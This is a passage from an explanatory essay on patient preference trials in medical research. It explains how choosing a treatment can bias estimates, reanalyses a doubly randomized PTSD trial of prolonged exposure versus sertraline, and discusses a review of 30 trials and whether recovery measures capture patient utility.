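A larger sample would solve the first problem, but it would not remove the formula's assumption that choosing a treatment does not itself affect the result. The formula uses the result of people who chose A for people who prefer A but were assigned it. According to Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, Long, Little and Lin call this assumption the exclusion restriction. Knox and colleagues call it the absence of a design effect, and their basic notation assumes it.

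Suppose that A gives every patient 9 and B gives every patient 7, whichever treatment they prefer. Choosing a treatment adds 1, perhaps because patients who choose feel more hopeful. As before, 60% prefer A.

| | People who prefer A | People who prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| They choose | 10 (on A) | 8 (on B) |
| The computer assigns A | 9 | 9 |
| The computer assigns B | 7 | 7 |

The researcher sees that the A choosers average 10 and that everybody assigned A averages 9. The formula gives

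(9 − 0.6 × 10) / 0.4 = 7.5

as the result on A of people who prefer B. The true figure is 9. The researcher will report that getting A against their wishes costs these people 1.5 points compared with the average patient on A, although it costs them nothing.

A health service could act on this mistake. People who prefer B score 8 when they choose it and are thought to score 7.5 when assigned A, so B looks better for them, but they would actually score 9 with A.

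The error is p / (1 − p) times the effect of choosing, where p is the share of patients who prefer A, so it grows as A becomes more popular. If 90% of patients prefer A, the formula gives the other 10% a score of zero on it. If choosing instead lowers the score by a point, for example through worry, the error has the opposite sign, and with 60% preferring A the formula gives people who prefer B a score of 10.5 on A. *Taking a chance*, a review of trial designs, describes Rücker's design as giving unbiased estimates of the effects of treatment, selection and preference, but this is true only if choosing has no effect of its own.

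### Asking everyone first

The researcher can fix this problem by asking all patients which treatment they prefer before the first randomization, a method that also worked for the tea drinkers. The researcher can then look at the results of patients who prefer B but were assigned A. In the example they score 9, as do the patients who prefer A and were assigned it, so the penalty disappears. The researcher can also measure the effect of choosing by comparing patients who chose A, who score 10, with patients who said they preferred A and were assigned it, who score 9.

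The repair depends on people stating their real preferences. Knox and colleagues recommend the same comparison for a different purpose. They assume that choosing has no effect, so they attribute a gap between the 10 and the 9 to people whose stated preferences differ from what they would choose. A researcher who trusts the stated preferences would attribute the same gap to an effect of choosing. The researcher can check the stated preferences of the patients who may choose against their actual choices. If nearly all of them choose what they said they preferred, misreporting can't explain much of the gap.

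Patients may not think hard about which treatment they prefer if their answers have no consequences. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) proposes trials with a survey that gives participants a reason to answer truthfully, much as a strategy-proof mechanism does for families ranking schools.

Asking patients which treatment they prefer may also change how they feel about the one they get. A patient who says she wants therapy and then gets pills has had a wish refused, unlike one whose doctor simply prescribed the pills. She may react with what researchers call resentful demoralization, which could make the results of an unwanted treatment worse than if nobody had asked. Knox and colleagues suggest putting a delay or unrelated questions between the preference question and the assignment. Researchers could also leave a random group of patients unasked to measure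 how much the question matters.

### Prolonged exposure or sertraline

*Doubly Randomized Preference Trial of Prolonged Exposure Versus Sertraline* (Zoellner, Roy-Byrne and colleagues, 2018) both recorded every patient's preference and randomized who could choose. Knox and colleagues knew of no study that had done both. The trial studied 200 adults with chronic post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), recruited in Seattle and Cleveland between 2004 and 2009. Prolonged exposure is a psychotherapy in which patients repeatedly recount the traumatic event and gradually face situations they avoid because of it. Sertraline is an antidepressant.

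Before randomization, every patient watched videos explaining both treatments and said which they preferred. About 61% preferred the therapy. College-educated patients were more likely to prefer it, and those who preferred it were slightly less depressed. A computer then randomly selected 97 patients to choose their treatment and assigned treatments to the other 103. Of those who could choose, 61 chose the therapy and 36 chose sertraline. Treatment lasted ten weeks, and the interviewers who assessed patients did not know which group each patient was in.

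Both treatments worked well. On an interview scale from 0 to 51, average symptoms fell from about 30 to 11 with therapy and 13 with sertraline. After ten weeks, 69% of the therapy patients and 55% of the sertraline patients no longer had PTSD. The counts in the trial also give recovery rates by preference:

| | Received therapy | Received sertraline |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred therapy | 70 of 95 (74%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |
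| Preferred sertraline | 10 of 21 (48%) | 35 of 54 (65%) |

Each group did better on the treatment it preferred. The therapy therefore did better overall partly because more of the patients who received it had wanted it. Zoellner and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and two of the four groups are small.

In the main comparison, 70% of the patients who got their preferred treatment recovered, compared with 41% of the patients who did not get theirs. But two-thirds of the first group had chosen their treatment, and nobody in the second group had, so the comparison mixes the effect of getting a preferred treatment with the effect of choosing it.

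The published figures are enough to separate the two. Zoellner and colleagues report that one extra patient recovered for every 6.3 who could choose, a difference of about 16 percentage points. If everyone who chose counts as having got their preference, this and the other totals imply the following:

| | Patients | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their treatment | 97 | 69 (71%) |
| Assigned the treatment they preferred | 52 | 36 (69%) |
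| Assigned the other treatment | 51 | 21 (41%) |

Patients who chose their treatment did only 2 points better than patients who happened to be assigned the one they wanted. Among assigned patients, those who got their preferred treatment did 28 points better than those who got the other one. About half of the assigned patients got the treatment they did not want, so getting the preferred treatment accounts for about 14 of the 16 points between patients who chose and patients who were assigned, and choosing accounts for the other 2.

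Zoellner and colleagues conclude that simply giving patients a choice matters, and suggest that choosing may itself be therapeutic. Their data offer little support for the second idea but don't rule it out, because with groups this size the true effect of choosing could be anywhere from about 14 points worse to 17 points better. On present evidence, a doctor who asked patients what they wanted and prescribed it would do about as well as one who left the decision to them.

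Two differences between the groups may also explain part of the 28 points. Patients who got the treatment they did not prefer were more likely to be on sertraline, which had the lower recovery rate overall. They also got less treatment. About a quarter of them dropped out after learning their assignment, compared with 4% of those who got their preference, and only 49% completed treatment, compared with 73%. Among patients on sertraline, the average daily dose was 62 mg for those who had wanted therapy and 144 mg for those who had wanted the drug. Some patients may have recovered less often because they got less of the treatment, rather than because an unwanted treatment works less well.

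Patients who got their preferred treatment averaged about 11 on the interviewers' rating of symptoms, the trial's main measure, and the others averaged about 15, but the difference was not significant. The gap was clearer in patients' own ratings. Two years later, 32% of those who had got their preference had PTSD, compared with 51% of the others, but by then patients who had not responded to one treatment had been able to try the other.

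Preference may matter more outside the trial, because only people willing to accept either treatment could enter. According to *A novel preference-informed complementary trial (PICT) design for clinical trial research*, those with the strongest aversion to medication probably stayed away. In another trial, for young people at risk of anorexia, so many parents wanted family therapy that the share refusing randomization rose to 75%.

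### Thirty trials

Johnson, Radunz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes*, reviewed 30 studies of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, with 7,055 participants. They excluded from their calculations trials in which patients who refused randomization got the treatment they wanted, since those patients may differ from the rest in many ways.

Across the 18 depression results that could be pooled, patients who chose their treatment or got the one they preferred ended up less depressed than patients who did not, by 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.27). This difference is small. A random patient from the first group would be less depressed than a random patient from the second about 55% of the time. The effect on dropping out was clearer. Across 17 studies, the odds of dropping out were 1.46 times as high for patients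 who had no choice or did not get their preference.

These averages combine two kinds of trial that measure different things. Some compare patients allowed to choose their treatment with patients assigned one. Others ask all patients which treatment they prefer, randomize them all, and compare those who got their preference with those who did not. If choosing has no effect of its own and half the assigned patients get their preferred treatment by chance, the difference in the first kind of trial will be half as large as in the second. Neither kind isolates the effect of choosing, which requires comparing choosers with people who were assigned the treatment they preferred.

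Johnson and colleagues had too few doubly randomized trials to pool them separately. Of the seven that measured depression, three found a benefit from offering a choice and four, including the two largest (500 and 221 participants), did not. None of the three that measured anxiety found a benefit, nor did the only one on binge eating. Counting trials is crude, because small trials often miss real effects. But only six of the 30 studies met the reviewers' standard for high quality, so there is little reason to expect better data to reveal a large effect.

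Trials of physical conditions give a similar figure. *Patients’ preferences within randomised trials* (2008) pooled individual data on 1,594 patients from eight trials on muscle, bone and joint problems. Those who got their preferred treatment did about 0.16 standard deviations better than those who had no preference. Everyone in these trials was assigned a treatment, so choosing can't have caused the difference.

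The evidence that choosing matters is stronger for placebos. In pooled experiments, people who choose their own sham treatment get about 0.3 standard deviations more relief than people who are assigned one, and the difference is larger when the placebo does little without a choice. Hope may matter less when a patient is also getting ten weeks of effective therapy.

### Recovery is not utility

All these trials measure health, which is only part of what a treatment is worth to a patient. The effect of choosing is the difference in utility between a chosen outcome and the same outcome when it is assigned, as with room 12. If choosing makes a patient attend more sessions and she recovers as a result, she has a different outcome, not a higher utility from the same one. If two patients recover equally well and one is glad that she decided for herself, the trial finds no difference, although the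 effect of choosing is positive.

Choosing can also improve health and still leave patients hardly better off. Suppose that recovering is worth 10 to a patient and not recovering is worth 4, and that patients who chose a treatment that failed lose another 3 points through regret. Take recovery rates of 71% for patients who may choose and 55% for those who may not, as in the PTSD trial:

| | Recovered | Not recovered | Average utility |
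|---|---|---|---|
| May choose | 0.71 × 10 = 7.1 | 0.29 × (4 − 3) = 0.29 | 7.39 |
| May not choose | 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 | 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 | 7.30 |

A 16-point gain in recovery becomes almost no gain in utility. The 3 points are invented, and many patients may feel no such regret, or may feel better for having decided. A trial that records only symptoms can't distinguish these cases.

Health economists have a measure called utility, and the PTSD trial collected two versions of it, according to *Minimal clinically important differences for the EQ-5D and QWB-SA*. For the EQ-5D, patients answer questions about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Their answers are converted into a single number, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. *Economic and health-related quality of life impacts of posttraumatic stress disorder*, a review, describes a study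 in which prolonged exposure was associated with better EQ-5D scores, especially among patients who preferred it.

These numbers are closer to decision utility than to what a patient feels. Economists usually get them by asking members of the public to choose between imaginary lives, such as ten years in poor health and fewer years in good health. Two patients who give the same answers on a health questionnaire get the same number, even if one chose her treatment and the other is still angry at having had no say. Her anger affects the number only if it leads her to report worse anxiety or depression.

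Researchers could ask patients about regret, relief and blame, and weight the answers as Bernheim and colleagues did with divisions of money. Comparing only the patients who recovered would bring back the selection effect if choosing keeps some people in therapy who would otherwise have left, because only the group that chose would include such people among its recovered patients.

The comparison would be cleaner for a treatment that works the same way whatever the patient does, such as a single injection. Researchers would record every patient's preference, let a random half choose, assign a treatment to the rest, and ask everyone how they felt about the treatment and the decision. If choosers and patients assigned their preferred injection recovered equally often, any difference in how they felt would be much better evidence of what choosing adds to or takes from the value of the same outcome.
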